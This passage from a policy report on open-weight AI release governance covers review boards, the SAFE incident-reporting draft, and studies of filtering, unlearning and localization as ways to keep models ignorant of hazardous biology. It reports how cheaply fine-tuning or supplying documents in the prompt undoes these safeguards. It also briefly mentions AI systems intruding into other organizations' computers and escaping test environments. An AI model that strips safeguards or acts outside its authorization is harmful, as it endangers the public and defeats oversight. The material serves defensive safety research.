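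A community would also need a rule for which releases to review, because Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, most of them small or slightly altered copies of others, and a board of three people can't read a proposal for each. Transparency would be harder too, because if the board announced that it had rejected a model for its skill with viruses, thieves would learn which weights to steal.

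The earlier example of eleven developers gives a rough idea of what such a board could achieve if its decisions were binding. Each developer had a 16 percent chance of wrongly favoring a harmful release. If a developer and two reviewers, each judging independently, decided by majority vote, that chance would fall to 7 percent. If the three averaged their estimates instead, it would fall to 4 percent.

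Separate panels for each company would not be enough. With eleven independent panels, the chance that at least one approved a harmful release would be 54 percent with voting and 37 percent with averaging. Both are lower than the 85 percent for developers deciding alone, but much higher than the chance with a single panel that decided once for all eleven. Most of the benefit therefore comes from sharing a panel, and much of it is lost if a developer can overrule that panel.

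Liang and colleagues offered their design as a sketch and recommended starting small. If anyone set up the board, it did not produce the common norms they wanted, since in 2025 Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel still found no industry standard for publishing weights.

One of the models for the proposal, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, has had more success. It reviews the social risks of research projects that apply for certain university grants. In a 2021 paper on its first year, Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported that more than half of the researchers they surveyed thought it had influenced the design of their projects. Researchers have a strong reason to take part because the university withholds the grant money until they complete the review. The biosafety committees that oversee laboratory work have similar leverage over biologists, but a review board controls nothing that a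 developer with finished weights and its own computers needs.

### Written guidance from the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, offers developers general advice instead of reviewing individual cases. On the website for *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer selects one of three levels of model capability and one of four kinds of release, and receives a list of practices. Some are a suggested minimum, and others are further recommendations.

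The minimum recommended practices for an openly released model with a narrow purpose, such as generating music, include a process for deciding when not to release a model and, where these make sense for the model, safety features that users cannot easily remove. Further recommendations include testing whether fine-tuning would undo the safeguards.

The list has practical advantages over a board. Any developer can use it the same day, without waiting for three people to read a proposal, and the Partnership on AI can revise it as models change. It also covers public releases, which the Stanford board would not.

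The weakness of the guidance is that developers apply it to themselves. The startup in the example could not honestly call its model narrow and low-risk, because one question for the middle level is whether a model could facilitate a biological attack. When a model might fit two levels, the developer should choose the higher. But nobody checks the choice, and nobody outside the company would know if the developer ignored half the list. The guidance could work better if a review board used it as a checklist.

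### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance is by far the largest organized effort among open-model developers and their customers. Nvidia launched it on July 27, 2026, three days after the statement in defense of open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that the alliance grew from about two dozen founding members to more than 120 in its first week or so. Its members include chipmakers, banks, security firms and several organizations that publish weights, such as Mistral and EleutherAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

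On September 2, Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source software projects. The alliance had been an awkward place for common standards because one company directed it, particularly a company that sells the chips on which open models run. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomed the move and wondered why Nvidia had not done this from the start. Competitors can now contribute code and research without strengthening a project that Nvidia controls.

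The Linux Foundation is neutral between vendors but supports openness. It signed the July statement against premature restrictions and set out its view of the alliance's work in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*. It might still judge a particular model fairly, but people who favor stricter limits would want other reviewers on the panel.

The alliance's public documents set no limit on releases. In the founding statement, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the members argue that "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems would weaken defensive capacity". They want to combine openness with strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and rapid repairs, but name no test that a model must pass before release. They also welcome SpaceXAI's plan to publish the weights of its model Grok.

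The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, likewise lists no conditions for publishing weights, and a company can join without promising to withhold anything. It invites members to contribute tools, models or research, work on shared standards and help shape advice for policymakers.

The members share software that a release review could use. According to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, the company's Garak program lets security teams check a model for data leaks and ways around its safeguards before it ships. Cognition, which makes coding software, has released an evaluation of alignment and security risks in models derived from open ones. These tools make testing cheaper, which would help address the complaint that only large companies can afford it. Each developer still decides whether to run them and what to do about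 a bad result.

### Reporting incidents through SAFE

The alliance's main proposal for rules is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. On August 4, the Linux Foundation published a draft for public comment, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in and a few days after Anthropic described attacks its own models made during tests. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies usually investigate such failures privately, so others learn little. Under SAFE, members would report incidents in confidence, and the exchange would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. The same process would apply to open and closed systems.

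Members would have to report whenever an AI system enters another organization's computers without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects something is wrong. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a rule directly relevant to the July incidents: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." An operator who believed the exercise was a simulation would still have to report it. Members would also report some near misses and preserve the evidence, including the system's instructions and the tools it used.

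The draft sets deadlines for disclosure. Members would warn affected organizations as soon as possible and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, tell customers about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours. They would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. They would then publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where security and legal constraints allow, and give an update on repairs within 90 days.

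The drafters took NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model. Since 1976 it has collected voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and close calls. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. It doesn't regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, so a pilot who made an honest mistake is better off reporting it.

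SAFE offers no formal safe harbor to companies that disclose damaging details, Axios notes. The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Support for a draft is weak evidence that companies will share such details later, when a report might give a customer grounds to sue.

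Most SAFE reports would come after something had gone wrong, so SAFE is not a precautionary limit. The Linux Foundation describes its purpose as shared learning rather than blame or enforcement. But the reports could give evidence to people who do set limits. If several members reported that models above a certain score on a hacking test had broken out of their test environments, a review board would have a better reason to use that score as a trigger.

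A board could also learn about a new danger before an equally capable open model was ready for publication. SAFE would receive a first report on a closed model's failure within days and an account of repairs within about three months, while open models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months. But SAFE would need reports from the companies with the strongest closed models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were outside the alliance when it published the draft. OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose their July incidents publicly, though they chose when and how much to reveal.

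A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep records and report an accident, but a criminal who uses the same model to attack a hospital won't file a report. The hospital might, but it may be unable to tell which model the attacker used. SAFE would probably collect much better evidence about accidents among careful operators than about deliberate misuse, which is the main worry about publishing weights.

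The choice of members will affect which incidents count as important. CircleID's *SAFE for whom*, a critique by a pilot, warns that organizations close to the leading AI markets will naturally build a system around their own concerns and vocabulary. It compares SAFE to the internet's system of names and addresses, which worked for about twenty years before its oversight gained international legitimacy in 2016. It recommends that SAFE still be built quickly, but with a wider range of countries and institutions involved from the start.

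For open weights, Chinese companies are the most obvious absence from the alliance. The membership list in Nvidia's founding statement includes companies from South Korea, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. If the alliance adopted a limit on releases, at least some of these four would need to accept it, because they publish most of the strongest open models.

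## Can a model stay ignorant of a dangerous subject once its weights are public?

A review board that found a model too skilled with viruses could ask its developer to publish a version without that skill. It is unclear whether a developer can make a version that stays ignorant, and until 2025 few researchers outside the large companies had tested this. The results suggest that leaving a subject out of training works much better than teaching a model to refuse questions about it. But someone with the weights, the right documents and some technical skill can still teach the model the subject, and in the experiments so far the computing has cost less than $100.

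### Why refusals don't survive publication

A model may learn from thousands of virology papers during pretraining, the long first stage of training. Developers usually teach it to refuse requests only after that stage. Refusal training changes how the model responds to questions about viruses, but what it learned from the papers is still in its weights. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that an attacker can remove the refusals with a short fine-tuning run or even a single edit to the weights, making the knowledge available again.

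Unlearning is a more ambitious approach, in which the developer fine-tunes the finished model to damage its knowledge of a subject. One version, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal activity whenever the subject comes up. Most of these methods fail quickly once an attacker can fine-tune the model, usually within several hundred steps. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text.

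*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* examines whether unlearning and related methods can remove a dangerous capability after a test has flagged it, withstand fine-tuning, and leave useful neighboring skills intact. The experiments used public models, with harmless facts and coding skills standing in for dangerous ones. No method met all three requirements. A developer that discovers a problem in a finished model therefore has no reliable way to remove it before publishing, which is a strong reason to decide what to leave out before training starts.

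### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its training data

Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a subject from a model's training data before training. The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a project of EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The team trained several models from scratch in the same way, some on all of the data and others on filtered data, so it could attribute any differences to the filter.

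The researchers used WMDP-Bio, an existing benchmark of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions, as a stand-in for dangerous biology. It covers facts about viruses, toxins and laboratory methods that are related to biological weapons but would not be dangerous by themselves. The benchmark's creators had also collected about 24,000 scientific papers on these topics and 66,000 on general biology, which gave the researchers examples of what to remove and what to keep.

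The first of the filter's two stages is a blocklist. A language model read about 15,000 of the papers on the stand-in subject, picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, and checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. The team dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A simple text search then checked 410 million web documents for these terms and passed those with fewer than two, almost 92 percent of the collection.

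The other stage is a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. It reads the documents flagged by the blocklist and estimates the probability that each is really about the stand-in subject. For example, a notice about covering coughs might mention pathogens, but the classifier should let it through. The team rejected any document with a probability above about 1 percent because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing relevant ones.

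Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion came from a higher-quality mixture with more science. The "strong filter" used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the web documents (about 35 million) and 9.36 percent of the later mixture. The "weak filter" treated the web documents the same way, but it removed a flagged document from the later mixture only if the classifier also flagged it. This reduced the share removed from that mixture to 4.96 percent, and the team filled the gap with documents the classifier had cleared.

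Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. In a test on labeled documents, the blocklist flagged 98 percent of those on the stand-in subject, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were on that subject. A published sample of the blocklist includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so it matters who writes such a list.

Even the most demanding version of filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed to train a model. A large developer could easily handle that, but it would have to filter before training, so it could not use the method on a model it had already trained.

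### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. The researchers therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version, called a cloze test, which never shows the model the options side by side and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own.

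| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the multiple-choice test, the filters removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though some of what remained may be skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the project, describes the filtered models' scores as close to random chance, which is true of the cloze test but not of the multiple-choice test.

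General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the model's score by less than two points on MMLU, a test of 57 school and professional subjects. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model. EleutherAI was surprised that removing so many harmless documents from the training data had so little effect, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. However, these tests measure broad ability, so they might not show whether the model had become less useful to a vaccine researcher.

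The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on text about the stand-in subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered model's original score. Models protected by circuit breaking returned to that score after a small part of the same fine-tuning. Circuit breaking failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary text unrelated to biology, so a user could remove it by accident. Fine-tuning on that ordinary text taught the filtered models nothing about the subject.

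O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering is more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining, but they don't claim that its protection is permanent. EleutherAI uses the word "resistance" rather than "robustness" because it expects that enough good data would overcome any filter. It hopes that resistance will be enough against people who don't have that data.

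### An ignorant model can still read

Filtering made much less difference when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. They had learned enough general biology and English to understand a passage about a subject missing from their training data.

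This matters because many people now use models that search the web and read what they find. Filtering is most useful as a safeguard when the dangerous information is hard to find, or when using it takes background knowledge that a few retrieved pages can't supply. The experiment tested whether a model could find an answer in an abstract, which is much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. It therefore doesn't show how much a filtered model with a search tool would help a real attacker.

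Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped. Models with both defenses often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. But every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text. The publisher of an open-weight model can't prevent users from doing both.

EleutherAI also sees a benefit for closed models in this result. A company could serve a filtered model to everyone and let it consult a restricted library only for trusted users, such as vaccine laboratories.

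Filtering also works better for some kinds of content than others. Other teams have removed toxic or hateful text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts are different because a model can learn them only from a few documents, whereas it can pick up insults or a willingness to help criminals almost anywhere. If they are right, a community could use filtering to keep a model from learning particular laboratory techniques, but not to make it behave well.

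### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text and still misses some of what it is meant to remove. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, but some contained occasional French phrases, and the model picked up some basic French. A filter that removed only documents mainly about French would have missed those phrases, and one that removed every page with a French phrase would have discarded a lot of English.

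In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in the training data to try to remove a model's medical ability while keeping its ability in biology. A small classifier marked the medical parts of each document, such as a remark about food poisoning in an article on growing vegetables. The model then either saw the marked words without learning to predict them, or saw a placeholder instead. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

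The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. They measured this by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. At the largest size, it would need about one-thirtieth of the filtered model's computation for document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth for replacing tokens. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

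The 7,000-fold figure shows how slowly a model learns medicine from data with almost no medicine in it. An attacker would instead fine-tune the model on medical text, which is far quicker. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models this way, undoing the token replacement took 13 times as much text as undoing a standard unlearning method. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. That is a much smaller advantage than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two studies used different subjects, models and measures of recovery.

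A model trained on data filtered by token replacement could still recognize the filtered subject well enough to refuse questions about it. After being trained to decline health questions, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine token replacement with refusals, although a downloader can still remove the refusals.

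Filtering has worked better in larger models, but that trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slip past the filter or that someone puts in a prompt. They call for tests on models larger than about seven billion parameters, and some of today's open-weight models are hundreds of times that size.

### Training against a subject

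Filtering removes documents about a subject, but the model can still learn the subject from the remaining text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added training to discourage this. They first removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents.

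The researchers measured how much medical text a model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Compared with filtering alone, suppression tripled that amount for their smallest model (113 million parameters) and multiplied it by 20 for the largest (about one billion). Performance on biology fell somewhat more than under document filtering alone, but less than under token filtering.

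The absolute amounts of text were small. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel. Suppression raised this to 2.09 million, which is still only 0.01 percent of the pretraining text. Suppression also looked less effective on medical questions, where the suppressed model did no worse than one with token filtering by the end of a longer attack.

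One filtered model recovered after training on 100,000 tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* had not fully recovered after 300 million, probably in part because recovery was measured differently. A model can get better at predicting the next word of a medical paper by learning the style and common vocabulary of such papers, which doesn't take much text. Answering exam questions requires learning many separate facts. A claim that a safeguard survives a certain number of tokens therefore means little unless it also specifies what the attacker was trying to recover.

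### One training run, two models

Filtering takes a subject away from everyone who uses the model, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but training a large model twice is very expensive. Knowledge localization can produce both models from a single training run. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. During training, the developer steers what the model learns from documents on that subject into the reserved part. After training, the developer can keep the whole model for trusted users and delete the reserved part from the copy it publishes.

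*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested this by reserving some weights for biology in a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Only the reserved weights could change when the model processed a biology article. The researchers switched those weights off for some of the other articles, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was worse at biology than models of the same general ability trained on filtered data. The method needed about 5 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

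The deletion was about as durable as filtering. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. A model whose training left out only biology took 325 steps, and one that had gone through unlearning took 50.

Localization has an advantage when labels are bad, as they often are in collections of hundreds of millions of documents. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. An ordinary filter would have let all of this text through. With localization, the remaining network learned only about as much Spanish from 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Once the reserved weights began to specialize in Spanish,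 they also absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabeled text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its model had a removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. A developer can produce 16 combinations of the four modules from one training run. A virology laboratory could receive the virology module without the one for nuclear physics, and the public could receive neither. At every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module came close to the effect of filtering.

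They also repeated the experiment with labels on only half of the data. With the modules deleted, the model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through its training. With filtering, the figure was 85 percent. Localization clearly worked better, but even a model at 60 percent is far from ignorant of the subjects. However, these were small models, and much of their apparent skill in a specialist subject may have been general skill in English.

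A developer relying on localization for an open-weight release would have to guard the deleted module as carefully as other companies guard a whole model. A thief who obtained the virology module could attach it to the public version and restore the subject at once, without fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant would blur the separation between modules.

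A more basic difficulty is that some subjects overlap too much to separate. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to remove a skill that shares most of its content with one people want to keep. Hacking is a likely example. A programmer who repairs a security flaw needs to understand how an attacker would exploit it, so a model with no knowledge of attacks would probably be a worse programmer. Detailed methods for altering a virus are easier to separate from everyday biology, but not from the rest of virology.

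### Undoing a filter on protein models for $80

Another study involving AISI had much less encouraging results for filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on proteins instead of sentences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters, and can then help predict how a mutation will change what the protein does. Researchers use such models to design medicines, and developers usually publish the weights. The same abilities might help someone design a more dangerous virus, so some developers already leave viral proteins out of the training data.

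The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As in the language studies, filtering had more effect on larger models. The largest unfiltered model made much better predictions about mutations in viral proteins than the smallest. The filtered models gained only 36 percent as much from the same increase in size, but 99 percent as much on other proteins.

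The damage was uneven. In the mutation tests on the largest model, the researchers could be confident of a loss for only one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV and which the unfiltered models had learned best. An average score can therefore hide how little a filter reduces what a model knows about some of the viruses that worry people most.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kinds of proteins they had left out, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was small compared with the gain. In the most expensive case, the computing cost between $47 and $79 at ordinary rental prices. That doesn't include the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is a reasonable omission for viral proteins because most of the data is already public.

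Larger models cost more to restore. For the model with 650 million parameters, the same task cost about $15. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. Nobody has tested this, and a protein model may be a poor guide to a large language model. Still, the higher cost for larger models is encouraging for filtering, since the models people worry about most are the largest.

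Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. A full attack of 10,000 steps takes about 10 hours on one high-end chip and costs about $50. They conclude that reversal would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. This estimate may be somewhat too low for a complete reversal, because EleutherAI reported that its filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one after the attack. Most people with a job could still afford the attack if it cost several times more.

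### Much harder, but still cheap

The two sets of results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards, which are extremely weak, whereas Maiwald and colleagues compared the cost of undoing filtering with what an attacker can afford. At $50 for 10,000 steps, the few hundred steps that undo a typical unlearning method cost about $2. Filtering makes the attack about 25 times as expensive, which is a real technical achievement, but an attacker still needs only $50.

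The advantage over unlearning also varies widely between experiments:

| Study | Method | Subject removed | Parameters | Effort to undo, compared with safeguards added after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Document filtering | Stand-in for dangerous biology | 6.9 billion | More than 10 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Document filtering | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times |
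| Rathi and Radford | Token replacement | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | Localization | Biology | 254 million | 7 times |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering and suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | 14 times |

Computing may not be the attacker's main expense. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly continue for thousands more, and they expect good data to be harder to obtain. The questions and documents for the WMDP benchmarks, which also covered subjects other than biology, cost more than $200,000 to produce. From this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. Truly dangerous material could be harder still to collect, since the people who know it best are usually careful with it. But an attacker doesn't need to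 write a benchmark, and no one has measured how good the data has to be.

Filtering is therefore most useful against people who lack data or skill. A teenager who downloads a model and switches off its refusals will learn little from it about the filtered subject. A trained virologist with a programmer friend could probably restore much of what was left out, and a government laboratory certainly could, but they are also the people who need a model's help least. A safeguard that stops only amateurs is worth having if the main fear is that AI will give amateurs dangerous abilities.

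However, this protection could disappear for everyone at once. If one skilled person restores the missing knowledge and uploads the altered weights, the teenager can download them. An attacker may not need the altered weights if another developer has published an equally capable model without a filter. In that case, the filter does little to reduce marginal risk.

These experiments show how a community that wants a precautionary limit can write a better test. If a rule requires only that a skilled team fail to restore a skill with $10,000 of computing, it omits the most important condition, which is what data the team may use. With a well-chosen collection of papers, the team might succeed for $50. If it had to find the papers itself, it might spend most of its time and money on that. A rule should also specify whether the team may put documents in the prompt, because this defeated filtering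 without any change to the weights.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the data as well as to the models. Their protein models learned about a family of viruses mostly from that family's own sequences, and did not readily generalize from those of other families. If laboratories required an application to access data on a few especially dangerous viruses, it would be harder to restore the missing knowledge to a filtered model. This could work for new data that few people have copied, but not for papers and sequences that are already on thousands of computers.

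## Who decides what a model should not know?

Before developers can filter training data, someone has to decide what to remove. In the cases developers have described publicly, a few researchers or company employees made that decision. The virologists who might have used the removed knowledge had no formal say, and neither did the people a misused model might harm.

### The choices behind one filter

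*Deep Ignorance* is the best-documented example. O'Brien and colleagues adopted the definition of hazardous biology set by the academics and consultants who wrote the WMDP benchmark. They used Meta's language model Llama 3.3 to list suspicious terms, and trained their classifier on papers that the benchmark's experts had sorted and general documents that a language model had labeled. They chose the classifier's cutoff themselves, along with the policy of removing too much rather than too little.

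The choice of cutoff depends on a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that keeping a dangerous document does harm H and discarding a harmless one does harm L. If a document has probability p of being dangerous, removing it makes sense when pH is greater than (1 − p)L. The team's cutoff of about 1 percent is right if keeping a dangerous document is about 99 times as bad as discarding a harmless one. Someone who thought it was only nine times as bad would choose a cutoff of 10 percent and keep more biology documents. A virologist and a biosecurity officer could agree about what a document contains and still disagree about that ratio.

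The benchmark's definition of the hazard was also written for producing test questions that were safe to publish. A company that copied the filter for a real product would be using the definition for a purpose it was not written for.

### What developers disclose

Companies say much less about their filters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says in one sentence that OpenAI filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. The card doesn't give the topics, the cutoff or the share of text removed. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but outsiders can't tell which datasets it cut or why it chose to remove half. OpenAI designed the filters for a closed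 model, so they may be too weak for one that anyone can download.

O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers, like OpenAI, mention filtering their training data but don't explain precisely what they removed or how. In their plain-language account, they suggest that companies keep quiet about training data because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. A developer may therefore keep its filter secret for reasons other than safety.

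Scientists who build biology models have been more open about what they leave out. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) because they did not want an openly shared model to help people design human viruses. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* states the exclusion publicly. The developers kept viruses that infect bacteria in the data, which preserved a useful application. Scientists have since used genome models to design new viruses of this kind, and doctors may be able to use them against antibiotic-resistant infections.

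The company EvolutionaryScale excluded different data from its protein model, ESM3-open. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on the US government's list of select agents and toxins. They also filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. The government uses its list to control which laboratories may keep dangerous organisms, so EvolutionaryScale relied partly on regulators' judgment of which organisms are dangerous. The company said that experts had tested the open version and judged its benefits greater than its risks, The Decoder reported.

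Maiwald and colleagues defined six nested sets of proteins for their experiments. The widest contains all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. The others narrow from all viruses to those that infect eukaryotes, those that infect humans, a group of especially worrying pathogens, and finally influenza A alone. A developer could describe any of the six as "dangerous viruses", and each choice would take different tools away from researchers.

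Evo 2's developers published a clear category of what they excluded, so people can argue with it. A plant scientist, for example, can object that the exclusion removed crop diseases as well as human ones. Nobody can object as specifically to OpenAI's filter.

*The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 article on governing such models, notes that the exclusions made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses, as intended, but that this also affects people who study those viruses for good reasons. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces an alternative, LucaVirus, a model made specifically for viruses, and explains that technical and biosafety problems had limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology. LucaVirus may be good for virology, but it also means that Evo 2's developers decided only what their own model would know.

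### Grading the data instead of the model

Fine-tuning can weaken these exclusions too. One group fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and the model got better at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity. Several members of that group then helped write *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes controlling the data itself. The proposal centers on five Biosecurity Data Levels, which grade data by what an AI model could learn from it.

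| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose access the provider logs and monitors |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
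| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and drugs | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at escaping immunity than known natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their programs on a secure computer system instead of taking the data away. They could not export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, so nobody could publish such a model. But Bloomfield and colleagues think that controlling the most dangerous data well would make it safer to publish other models openly, because an attacker would have less of that data to fine-tune them with.

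The scientist in charge of a project would assign a level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool. A committee at the scientist's institution or in the region would check the level by a guaranteed deadline. The US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, including experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to set the rules. These would cover private companies as well as researchers with government grants. The board would review the most worrying types of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body.

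Bloomfield and colleagues chose this design because of problems with earlier oversight. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) decide who may see people's genetic data. They can take months, some scientists find their decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The NIH also funds much of the research it oversees, and it leaves many decisions to committees at the scientists' own institutions. Bloomfield and colleagues want an overseer that isn't hostile to scientists and doesn't fund them.

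They also want rules that leave little room for personal judgment. They criticize existing US policies for relying on scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They acknowledge that the board would have to replace these definitions with specific lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it did, two honest scientists could assign the same dataset to different levels.

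*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, raises the more practical objection that the proposed levels might have restricted much of the early pandemic research on how mutations in the coronavirus's spike protein affected its ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to declare that an outbreak is significant. Scientists published the virus's genome around January 10, 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30. If the exception had depended on that declaration, researchers would have lost almost three weeks. Restrictions on earlier studies of related viruses could also have left them less prepared.

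Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed governing a narrow band of biological data much as hospitals govern sensitive health records. But the proposal applies only to new data, does not address hacking, and would need similar rules in every country with major biology laboratories.

### Who is best placed to choose?

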